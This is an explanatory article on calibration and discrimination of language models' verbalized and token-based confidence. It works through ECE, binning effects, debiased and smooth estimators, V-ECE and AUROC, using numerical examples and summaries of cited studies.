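# Calibration and discrimination in language models' reports of their own confidence

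## What are the two ways in which stated confidence can be right?

Confidence scores can have two properties, calibration and discrimination, and neither guarantees the other. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give one with every answer. For example, a model that has said which of two canals is longer may write "90%" when asked how likely that answer is to be correct. The scores are calibrated if answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time, answers scored 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. They discriminate if right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are.

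*The Effects of Gender and Instructions* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981), a study of human judgment, opens with a two-part question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and what is the probability that your choice is correct? Researchers now test language models in much the same way. The model gives an answer, a grader marks it right or wrong, and the experimenter records the model's stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Calibration and discrimination are both calculated from these marks and numbers.

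In symbols, confidence is perfectly calibrated when

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that occurs. Take all the answers with confidence p, and the fraction of them that are right is p. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use this definition for language models, and Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, gave essentially the same one for people. If only 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, the source of those answers is overconfident. If 95% are right, it is underconfident.

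Calibration is a property only of a set of answers. A person who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 has not made a mistake if it turns out to be false, since that should happen three times in ten. But as Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, if the person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, something is wrong with the assessments.

Discrimination concerns order. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random from the same set. The scores discriminate when

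P(right answer has the higher confidence) > P(wrong answer has the higher confidence)

and they discriminate perfectly when every right answer scores above every wrong one. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of such pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it. The size of the gap between two scores is irrelevant. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give an extreme case: someone who states 100% on every correct response and 99% on every incorrect one. The discrimination is perfect, because a cut between 99 and 100 sorts all the errors from all the successes. The calibration is dreadful, because the responses at 99% are never right.

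### One hundred answers and two signals

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The share of correct answers, called the base rate or overall accuracy, is 0.60. We can assign confidence scores to these answers in two ways. Signal A is 0.60 for every answer. Signal B is 0.99 for half of the answers and 0.80 for the other half.

| Signal | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Fraction right |
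|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.99 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.30 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.60, and exactly 60% of the answers are right. Anyone who knew the overall accuracy could produce the same signal without reading the questions. It is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because the 40 wrong answers get the same score as the 60 right ones. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant score equal to the accuracy can have zero calibration error and give no useful ranking.

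Signal B is badly overconfident. Its average confidence is just under 0.90, but the accuracy of the answers is 0.60. Most of the excess is in the lower group, where a confidence of 0.80 implies 40 right answers out of 50 and only 15 are right. Yet signal B helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because 35 of the 40 errors are in that group. A reader who kept only the answers marked 0.99 would have 45 right out of 50. If the reader used signal A to pick 50 answers, 30 would be right on average, the same as picking at random. The separation in B is still far from perfect, since 5 errors are marked 0.99 and 15 correct answers are marked 0.80.

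The model gives the same answers in both rows of this comparison, so B's advantage over A does not come from knowing more about canals or anything else. According to Servajean and Servajean, users misread a score that is poorly calibrated and learn nothing from one with no discrimination at all.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Recalibration replaces each confidence value with the hit frequency observed for that value, or with a fitted approximation to it. For signal B, this turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.80 into 0.30. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these 100 answers, and discrimination is unchanged because the first group still ranks above the second. Recalibrating signal A leaves its 0.60 unchanged. Zhu and Ebert, who explain how to verify weather forecasts, state that a statistical correction can in principle always make forecasts match observed frequencies,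 but cannot improve how well the forecasts separate one kind of day from another.

Recalibration requires a set of graded answers, and the corrected values hold only as long as new questions resemble the old ones. It can also make a weak signal look better than it is. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares several methods, some of which use temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence values through a single parameter. The fitted temperatures were high enough to lower confidence on every question, which brought it closer to the real accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

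### Where the distinction comes from

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every forecast carry a numerical weight showing how confident the forecaster was. Lichtenstein and colleagues report the results of 1,951 of his predictions. Those with a weight of 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for a weight of 4 and 78.7% for a weight of 3 ("doubtful"). Cooke's weights therefore discriminated rather well, but we can't assess their calibration because a weight of 4 doesn't stand for any particular frequency.

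That question makes sense only once forecasters state probabilities, which American forecasters were doing routinely by the 1960s. In one large set of United States Weather Bureau forecasts of rain and snow from 1967 and 1968, the stated probability for the period right after the forecast differed from the observed frequency by only 0.03 on average. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split a standard score for probability forecasts into separate parts, including "reliability" (calibration) and "resolution" (how far the observed frequency for each stated probability lies from the overall frequency).

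Psychologists began studying stated confidence in experiments on perception and memory, asking people how sure they were of each response. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) quote the early psychologist Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally went together but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". The strict definition of calibration dates from 1957, when an experimenter named Adams showed people briefly lit words and instructed them that, of the responses they made with confidence p, about p percent should be correct.

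An experiment that Oskamp published in 1962, described in detail by Lichtenstein and colleagues, shows why psychologists needed more than one measure. Undergraduates looked at personality-test profiles of hospital patients, judged whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons, and gave the probability that they were right. At first they were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.78. Oskamp then trained half of them to judge the profiles better. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, their confidence stayed at 0.78, and their calibration improved. He trained the other half to state better probabilities. Their confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.74, their accuracy stayed at 68%, and their calibration improved too. Oskamp could not have told from better calibration alone which students had learned to read the profiles better.

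These two fields use the word "reliability" differently: Murphy used it for calibration, while Fleming and Lau list it among the names for discrimination. Fleming and Lau's own term for discrimination is metacognitive sensitivity, and they call a general tendency towards high or low confidence metacognitive bias. Metacognition means the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Recent work on language models has adopted the psychological terms. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), uses "metacognitive sensitivity" and "metacognitive calibration". The words "calibration" and "discrimination" are less ambiguous, and they don't imply anything about what goes on inside the model.

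### Where the number comes from

A person in Oskamp's experiment could only state a number. With a language model the experimenter has more choice.

Verbalized confidence is the probability or confidence category that a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It can be a percentage, a digit from 0 to 9 or a word such as "high", and a user can get it from any chatbot without access to the model's internals. Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its answer. For a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability of the chosen letter, which Eusebi and colleagues describe as the default approach.

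P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues studied this self-evaluation in 2022, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding that models could judge the correctness of their own answers rather well. Another method uses repetition instead of self-evaluation. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times and uses the agreement among the sampled answers, such as the share that match the most common one, as the confidence score.

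All of these produce numbers that can be compared with the marks, so the two definitions and the lesson of signals A and B apply to each of them. The written number is the one most users see, and it tends to be high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average in the option they favoured. Accuracy rose clearly with confidence, so the numbers were informative. But an average can hide errors in both directions. The models tended to be overconfident on some tasks, such as logical reasoning, and were underconfident on an easier level of one test, where they stated 80.5% confidence but were right 92.0% of the time.

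Calibration and discrimination also differ in real measurements, though less neatly than in the example. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbalized confidence with a signal from inside the model and with agreement among sampled answers. The researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated of the three and verbalized confidence the worst, but the results did not show this. Expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for the internal signal and 0.043 for agreement, differences that could be due to chance. On Murphy's resolution, however, agreement scored more than twice as high as verbalized confidence. The ECE comparison is rough because the figures come from a somewhat different set of questions for each signal,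 but judged by ECE alone, the three signals would have seemed equivalent.

Training can improve a model's calibration while worsening its discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems to state better confidence values, then tested it on general questions outside mathematics. Its ECE fell from 46.94 to 25.49 on a scale of 100, which means its stated confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy. Its AUROC also fell, from 65.71 to 61.20, where 50 is no discrimination, so its stated confidence distinguished its correct answers from its errors less well.

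### A third question

Good calibration is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence comes from introspection. Signal A is perfectly calibrated, but a one-line program that prints 0.60 could have produced it. The problem is not limited to constant scores. Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small, so they reject the score as a test of expertise.

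Discrimination seems to be better evidence that a model inspects itself, because scores that separate right answers from wrong ones must draw on some information about the particular case, but that information could come from the question. Suppose the 50 answers marked 0.99 in signal B were about capital cities and the other 50 were about the dates of obscure treaties. Someone who had never seen the model at work might have sorted them the same way. Showing that a model inspects itself would require evidence of privileged access, meaning that the model has information about its own states that an outside observer could not get from the same inputs and outputs.

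Researchers disagree about how much language models monitor themselves. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models behave as if they monitor their own processing, and others that find models still far from giving effective confidence judgments. So researchers also have to ask whether calibration or discrimination could show that a model monitors its own processing.

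## How is calibration measured, and what does binning do to the result?

Calibration is simple to check when many answers share a confidence value, as in signals A and B. But token confidence can differ slightly from one answer to the next. If only one answer has a confidence of 0.7312, the fraction correct at that value must be either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction correct. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), uses this method. Binning can lower or raise the measured error, and two reasonable choices of bins can lead to different conclusions about the same answers.

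### From a diagram to a number

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. It grew out of similar tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). The range from 0 to 1 is split into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and each answer goes into the bin that contains its confidence. Each bin becomes one point on the plot, with the average confidence of its answers on the horizontal axis and the fraction that are right on the vertical axis.

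Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence. (Wang's 2023 survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, reverses these.) Signal A gives a single point at (0.60, 0.60), on the diagonal. Signal B gives two points, (0.99, 0.90) and (0.80, 0.30), both below the diagonal.

A good diagram also shows how many answers each point represents. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adds two overlaid histograms at the bottom of the plot, one of confidence in correct answers and one of confidence in incorrect answers, so the reader can also judge discrimination from it.

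ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the fraction right in the bin, conf(b) is its average confidence, and the sum runs over all bins that contain answers. For signal A, the only bin has a gap of |0.60 − 0.60|, so ECE is 0. For signal B, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.50 and each bin holds half of the answers:

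ECE = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.295

The confidences in signal B are therefore off by about 30 percentage points on average. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so a reader who sees only 0.295 can't tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

Naeini and colleagues introduced ECE in 2015. Two years later, Guo and colleagues used it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* to study classifiers that assign a probability to every possible label. They divided the probability range into equal-width bins and used only the probability of the classifier's top label, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes. Guo's group used 15 bins, which became the usual choice. Some later variants average the error over all possible labels, but these have no obvious use when a language model gives one answer and one confidence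 score.

Two other variants keep the bins but change how the gaps are combined. Root-mean-square calibration error squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then takes the square root. For signal B it is √(0.5 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.50²) ≈ 0.36, higher than ECE because squaring gives the large gap more influence. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer it for that reason, since extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.50 for signal B. It suits cases where poor calibration in even one confidence range would be dangerous, but a bin with only three answers can determine the result.

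All of these are estimates. ECE estimates the average gap one would find with unlimited answers and no bins, which Roelofs and colleagues call the true calibration error. Papers use these names differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, define ECE as the quantity without bins and then use bins to approximate it.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.55 and another 100 a confidence of 0.59. In the first group, 65% of the answers are right, and in the second, 49% are. Each confidence value is off by 0.10, in opposite directions. With ten equal-width bins, all 200 answers land in the bin between 0.5 and 0.6. The average confidence there is 0.57 and the fraction right is also 0.57, so ECE is zero.

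With unlimited data, binning can hide error in this way but never add any. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. They also show that for any set of bins and any continuous range of confidences, there are outcomes for which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They tested an image classifier that they had recalibrated with a simple fitted curve. With the usual 15 bins, its root-mean-square calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins gave higher values, and they concluded that the real error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate.

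Errors can also cancel between datasets. If a model's stated confidence is always 0.80, and it is right on 60% of mathematics questions and 100% of an equal number of trivia questions, the pooled error is zero whatever bins are used. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a study of recalibration for language models, avoids this by computing each measure separately for every dataset and then averaging the results.

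### Noise that counts as error

Small samples have the opposite effect. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences all lie close to 0.7 without being identical, and sort 200 of its answers into ten bins of 20. We expect 14 right answers in each bin, but the actual number varies by luck. The standard deviation of the fraction right is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.102

ECE takes the absolute value of each deviation, so a bin with 12 right and a bin with 16 right both add error instead of cancelling out. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore 0.80 × 0.102 ≈ 0.08, even though the true error is zero.

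With 2,000 answers, each bin holds 200, the standard deviation falls to 0.032, and the expected ECE is about 0.026. More generally, a perfectly calibrated model with N answers near confidence p in B equal-count bins has an expected ECE of about

0.80 × √(p(1 − p) × B / N)

Halving the sampling noise in expected calibration error (ECE) takes four times as many answers or a quarter as many bins. An ECE of 0.08 on 200 questions could reflect serious miscalibration or none.

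Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated this with more realistic confidences. They copied the distribution of confidence scores from an image classifier, simulated answers whose probability of being right equalled their score, and computed the calibration error with 15 equal-width bins on samples of 200. Across a million simulations, the standard estimate was systematically far too high. In further simulations, the bias was worst for the models with the least true error, so the measure is least reliable for the models researchers most want to identify. The classifiers are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any list of confidences and right-or-wrong marks.

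The same researchers asked how many answers it takes to detect miscalibration. They simulated confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and allowed a false alarm in 5% of cases. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. The number of questions in tests of language models often falls between these two figures. For example, the three question sets used in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of how models report confidence on different scales, have 817 to 1,319 questions each.

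### How many bins, and of what kind

Using more bins reduces the amount of real calibration error that ECE misses, but increases the amount of noise it includes. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) analyse both effects in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. Because the effects are opposed, ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many answers. Their bound on the remaining bias shrinks at the same cube-root rate. The analysis also assumes that confidence varies continuously, which is plausible for token confidence but false for a model that repeatedly writes "90%" and "95%".

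The number of bins can change a study's conclusion. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares signals on 842 questions for which all of them were available. With 15 bins, ECE was 0.037 for verbalized confidence and 0.050 for a signal read from inside the model. With 10 bins, the same answers and confidences gave 0.033 and 0.034, which nearly erased the difference. The low ECE of verbalized confidence is also less impressive than it looks, because the values clustered near the base rate of 28%, much as in signal A.

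Bins can have equal width, or they can hold equal numbers of answers. Confidences tend to crowd together near 1, and Nixon and colleagues point out that one or two equal-width bins then determine most of the ECE, while the rest are almost empty. Equal-count bins divide the crowded region more finely. In Nixon and colleagues' experiments on one image classifier, measures with equal-count bins ranked recalibration methods more consistently as the number of bins went from 10 to 50. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates for every binned estimator they tried. But equal-count binning may put a sparse region into one very wide bin, where errors can cancel.

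The choice of bins matters little when a model is badly overconfident everywhere, because gaps of the same sign don't cancel. With all 100 answers of signal B in a single bin, average confidence is 0.895, accuracy is 0.60, and ECE is still 0.295. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems with added noise and found an average confidence of 0.98. It computed ECE with 10, 15 and 20 bins, both equal-width and equal-count, and got 0.610 all six times. With a better signal in place of that confidence, ECE ranged only from 0.115 to 0.124. Binning can't explain a drop from 0.61 to 0.12, but it could explain a difference between 0.037 and 0.050.

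### A jump at one half

Even the true calibration error, with unlimited data and no bins, can jump from 0 to almost one half when confidences change by an arbitrarily small amount. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) show this in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* with an example like this one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and every answer has a confidence of exactly 0.5, so the error is 0. If the confidence of every wrong answer falls to 0.499 and that of every right answer rises to 0.501, the error becomes 0.499, because answers at 0.499 are never right and answers at 0.501 always are.

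With equal-width bins, the ECE in this example depends on whether the number of bins is even or odd. An even number puts a bin edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of 0.499. With an odd number, 0.5 is in the middle of a bin, so both groups fall into that bin and the ECE is 0.

The large value is correct by the definition, since answers that are always right should have a confidence of 1. But it poorly describes how far the confidences are from being calibrated, because moving each of them by 0.001 would make the calibration perfect. Błasiok and colleagues therefore propose measuring the smallest average change in the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. For researchers who still want to use bins, they recommend shifting all the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result,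 which gives an upper bound on the distance. With ten bins, this adds about 0.1, which is more than many reported ECE values.

The jump's practical importance is less clear. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) characterize exactly where such discontinuities occur and ask what they mean for existing results. Spoken confidences are unlikely to split into 0.499 and 0.501, but token confidences can, because they can differ slightly on every answer.

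### Round numbers

Binning causes a different problem for verbalized confidence, because models mostly write round numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, three values made up at least 78% of every model's reports on a 0–100 scale. Values such as 0.8 and 0.9 fall on the edges of ten equal-width bins, so the result depends on whether a value on an edge is counted in the bin above or below it.

Conventions differ. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, each bin includes its upper edge, so 0.9 belongs with 0.85. In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), each bin includes its lower edge, so 0.9 belongs with 0.95. The difference can be large. Suppose a model uses three values:

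| Confidence | Answers | Right | Fraction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |

If bins include their upper edge, the answers at 0.85 and 0.90 share a bin whose average confidence and fraction right are both 0.875. The answers at 0.95 have no gap either, so ECE is 0. If bins include their lower edge, the answers at 0.85 are alone in a bin with a gap of 0.10, and the other two groups share a bin with a gap of 0.05. ECE is then one third of 0.10 plus two thirds of 0.05, or about 0.067. Papers that report only "ECE with 10 bins" don't specify which convention they followed.

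The simplest solution is to treat each spoken value as its own group. In the example, the gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and the average is 0.067 under any convention. Błasiok and Nakkiran, who otherwise argue against bins, say this is reasonable for forecasters who use only a few values, such as Finnish meteorologists who gave the chance of rain in multiples of 10%. The models that Dai and Wang tested used between 15 and 28 different values, so the method is practical for language models too, as long as rare values are pooled or the diagram shows how few answers they have.

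Equal-count bins work badly when many answers share the same confidence. If 40% of the answers have a confidence of 0.95, using ten equal-count bins splits them arbitrarily among several bins, which adds noise for no benefit. For a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers at exactly 0.7, the expected ECE is about 0.026 when the answers are grouped by value, but 0.08 when they are split arbitrarily into ten bins of 20.

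### Better estimators

Since the size of the noise is predictable, one remedy is to subtract it. In a bin with n_b answers, the squared gap is too large on average by the variance of the fraction right. The debiased estimator, which meteorologists developed and Kumar and colleagues analysed, subtracts an estimate of that variance in each bin:

(conf(b) − acc(b))² − acc(b) × (1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1)

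The weighted average of these terms estimates the square of the root-mean-square error. In the example with 20 answers per bin near 0.7, noise adds an average of 0.0105 to the squared gap and the correction subtracts the same amount on average, so the expected result is zero, the correct value. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers required to reach a given accuracy grows with the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but only with the square root of the number of bins for the debiased one.

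The correction does not remove errors that cancel within a bin, so it best suits stated confidence grouped by value, where all answers in a group share one confidence and only noise remains to be corrected. Values that occur only once have to be pooled, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The result can also be negative, which is awkward to report but expected when a bias is removed from an estimate near zero.

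Roelofs and colleagues propose a way to choose the number of bins from the data, which they call a monotonic sweep. It starts with a few equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reason that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, so a fall is probably noise from bins that are too small. Across their simulations of realistic classifiers, the method's average bias was about a third lower than the debiased estimator's. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models.

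They also tested whether the choice of estimator affects a practical decision. For each of ten image classifiers, they used the estimated error to choose one of three recalibration methods: histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin), temperature scaling, or isotonic regression (which fits a step function that can only rise). The standard 15-bin estimate led to the right choice in 3 of the 10 cases, about as often as choosing at random would, and the sweep did so in 7. Ten cases are few, and the comparison somewhat favours the sweep. The "right" method was the one with the lowest error according to curves the researchers fitted to the data, and all of those curves rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes.

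The sweep can miss calibration errors when that assumption is false. In the example of cancelling errors, 65% of the answers given with 0.55 confidence and 49% of those given with 0.59 were right. With two bins, accuracy would fall as confidence rose, so the sweep would keep one bin and give an error of zero. Roelofs and colleagues defend the assumption for classifiers whose training directly rewards accurate probabilities, but it is less obviously true of a number that a language model writes as text. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) nevertheless uses the sweep for all of its calibration measurements, because ordinary ECE is so sensitive to the choice of bins.

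Smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces bins with weighted averages. At every point on the confidence scale, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over all the answers, giving nearby answers more weight according to a bell curve of width σ. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale, weighting each by how many answers lie near that point. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the result falls as σ grows. The method uses the one width at which the result equals σ, which a computer can find quickly by binary search, so the user has no settings to choose.

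Applied to the earlier examples, with unlimited data, the measures compare as follows:

| Example | True error | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal B | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Cancelling errors at 0.55 and 0.59 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers at 0.499, right ones at 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.02 |

Smooth ECE catches part of the cancelling errors and has no jump at one half. It does this by approximating the distance from calibration that Błasiok and colleagues defined, which differs from the true calibration error. The approximation is loose, since smooth ECE is only guaranteed to lie between half the distance and twice its square root. A smooth ECE of 0.10 could therefore mean a distance anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.20. Błasiok and colleagues proved that no measure using only confidences and marks can do fundamentally better.

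*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the smoothed diagrams for leaving out sharpness, roughly how informative the confidences are about individual outcomes, and finds that this made some recalibration methods hard to compare. The name "smooth ECE" is also ambiguous, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses it for a different measure with a fixed width and lists a separate "smooth calibration error".

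The most recent proposal, V-ECE, deals with noise by using held-out data. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *V-ECE* that ordinary ECE uses the same answers to find the direction of each bin's error and to measure its size. Chance variation that affects the first step also inflates the second. V-ECE splits the answers into five parts, fits a recalibration curve on four of them, and measures on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for measurement. It uses the curve only to determine whether a given confidence is too high or too low. If it is too high, each held-out answer contributes its confidence minus its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and if it is too low, the outcome minus the confidence.

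In signal B, a fitted curve would lower the confidence of 0.80. Each wrong answer in that group then contributes 0.80 and each right answer contributes −0.20. With 30% of them right, the average is 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.50, which is the true gap. For a perfectly calibrated model, the direction of the curve is due to chance and unrelated to the held-out answers, so the contributions average out to zero. If the curve moves the confidence in the wrong direction, the contributions are negative on average. Any bias in V-ECE is therefore downward, although replacing negative totals with zero, as Berta and colleagues do, brings back a slight upward bias.

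To test it, Berta and colleagues built datasets with a known true error from the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE's advantage in overall accuracy was smaller. The default V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE in 15 equal-count bins at estimating the average absolute gap, the quantity that ECE estimates, and the median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. Estimators without held-out data were better at ranking eight models by this error, perhaps because a bias that all models share has little effect on their ranking. The classifiers used tabular data rather than text, and the median true error was only 0.012, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how these estimators would perform on language models whose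 stated confidence is off by 0.10 or more.

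## How is discrimination measured, and how does it depend on accuracy?

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is simple to calculate and doesn't require grouping confidence values into bins. But the result depends on how often confidence values tie, which questions the test contains and how accurate the model is. Grading mistakes also affect it. In 2026, correcting the grader overturned the main finding of a study of four language models.

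### Counting pairs

Recall that AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. In signal A every answer has a confidence of 0.60, so all the pairs tie and AUROC is 1,200 / 2,400 = 0.5, the value for no discrimination. Signal B gives a better result:

| Confidence of right answer | Confidence of wrong answer | Pairs | Credit |
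|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 45 × 35 = 1,575 | 1,575 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 45 × 5 = 225 | 112.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 15 × 35 = 525 | 262.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 0 |

The credits add up to 1,950, so AUROC is 1,950 / 2,400 = 0.8125.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. Signal B has one useful threshold, between 0.80 and 0.99, with 75% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones above it. The area under the straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.125, 0.75) and on to (1, 1) is again 0.8125.

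AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values. If a function f is strictly increasing, f(a) is greater than f(b) exactly when a is greater than b, so applying f leaves every pair's credit unchanged. Signal B keeps its AUROC of 0.8125 after recalibration, and would keep it even if underconfident values of 0.02 and 0.01 replaced 0.99 and 0.80. AUROC therefore doesn't measure overconfidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC because the numbers that models state are often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well.

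### Ties

A change that merges different values, such as rounding, is not strictly increasing and can alter AUROC. Each new tie counts as half, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. In signal B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 95% of the 1,650 untied pairs, but the 750 ties lower the AUROC to 0.81. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, even if it contains excellent information about which of its answers are wrong.

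Verbalized confidence scores are often tied because models use so few numbers. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so an answer marked 100 was hardly more likely to be right than the average answer. These figures imply that the model gave 100 to about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. No right answer can outrank a wrong answer marked 100, so AUROC could not exceed about 0.57 even if the model ordered its other answers perfectly. Dai and Wang nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.79. All of these figures are averages over three test sets, which may explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it, so I would treat their AUROC values with caution.

 

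Del and colleagues' results illustrate how ties can lower AUROC. They had three reasoning models attempt each question several times, and compared verbalized confidence, agreement between attempts, and the average of the two. With two attempts per mathematics question, AUROC was 0.73 for verbalized confidence, 0.71 for agreement and 0.84 for the average. Two attempts either agree or disagree, so agreement has only two possible values and many answers tie. Adding verbalized confidence breaks most of those ties, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

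### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence on every easy question and gets 90% of them right, and reports 0.5 on every hard question and gets 50% right. Within each group, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, AUROC is 0.74, because most of the right answers are to easy questions and most of the wrong ones are to hard ones. On a test with 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones, it is 0.65. The model behaves the same way in both tests, and a program that knew only which questions were hard would get the same AUROC.

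AUROC values from different test sets are therefore not comparable. Del and colleagues had the same three models answer each question once, and the AUROC for verbalized confidence averaged 0.57 on law questions and 0.79 on business and engineering questions.

Comparing models on the same questions removes this problem. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test of academic and professional knowledge. AUROC for verbalized confidence ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average across models was 0.750 on applied professional subjects, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. The applied subjects had the lowest accuracy of the six subject groups, so easy questions do not explain their high AUROC. They also include law, the weakest subject in Del and colleagues'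 tests, so a subject's results on one set of questions may not hold on another.

An overall AUROC can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 on all its questions, but 0.889 on the applied ones and 0.485, about chance level, on natural science. Such breakdowns need many wrong answers, though, and accurate models give few. In half of the combinations of model and subject group, Cacioli had 20 errors or fewer, and the typical 95% interval was about 0.20 wide. When Cacioli split the questions randomly in half, a model's pattern of strong and weak subjects in one half correlated at only about 0.16 with its pattern in the other. AUROC over all subjects was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models.

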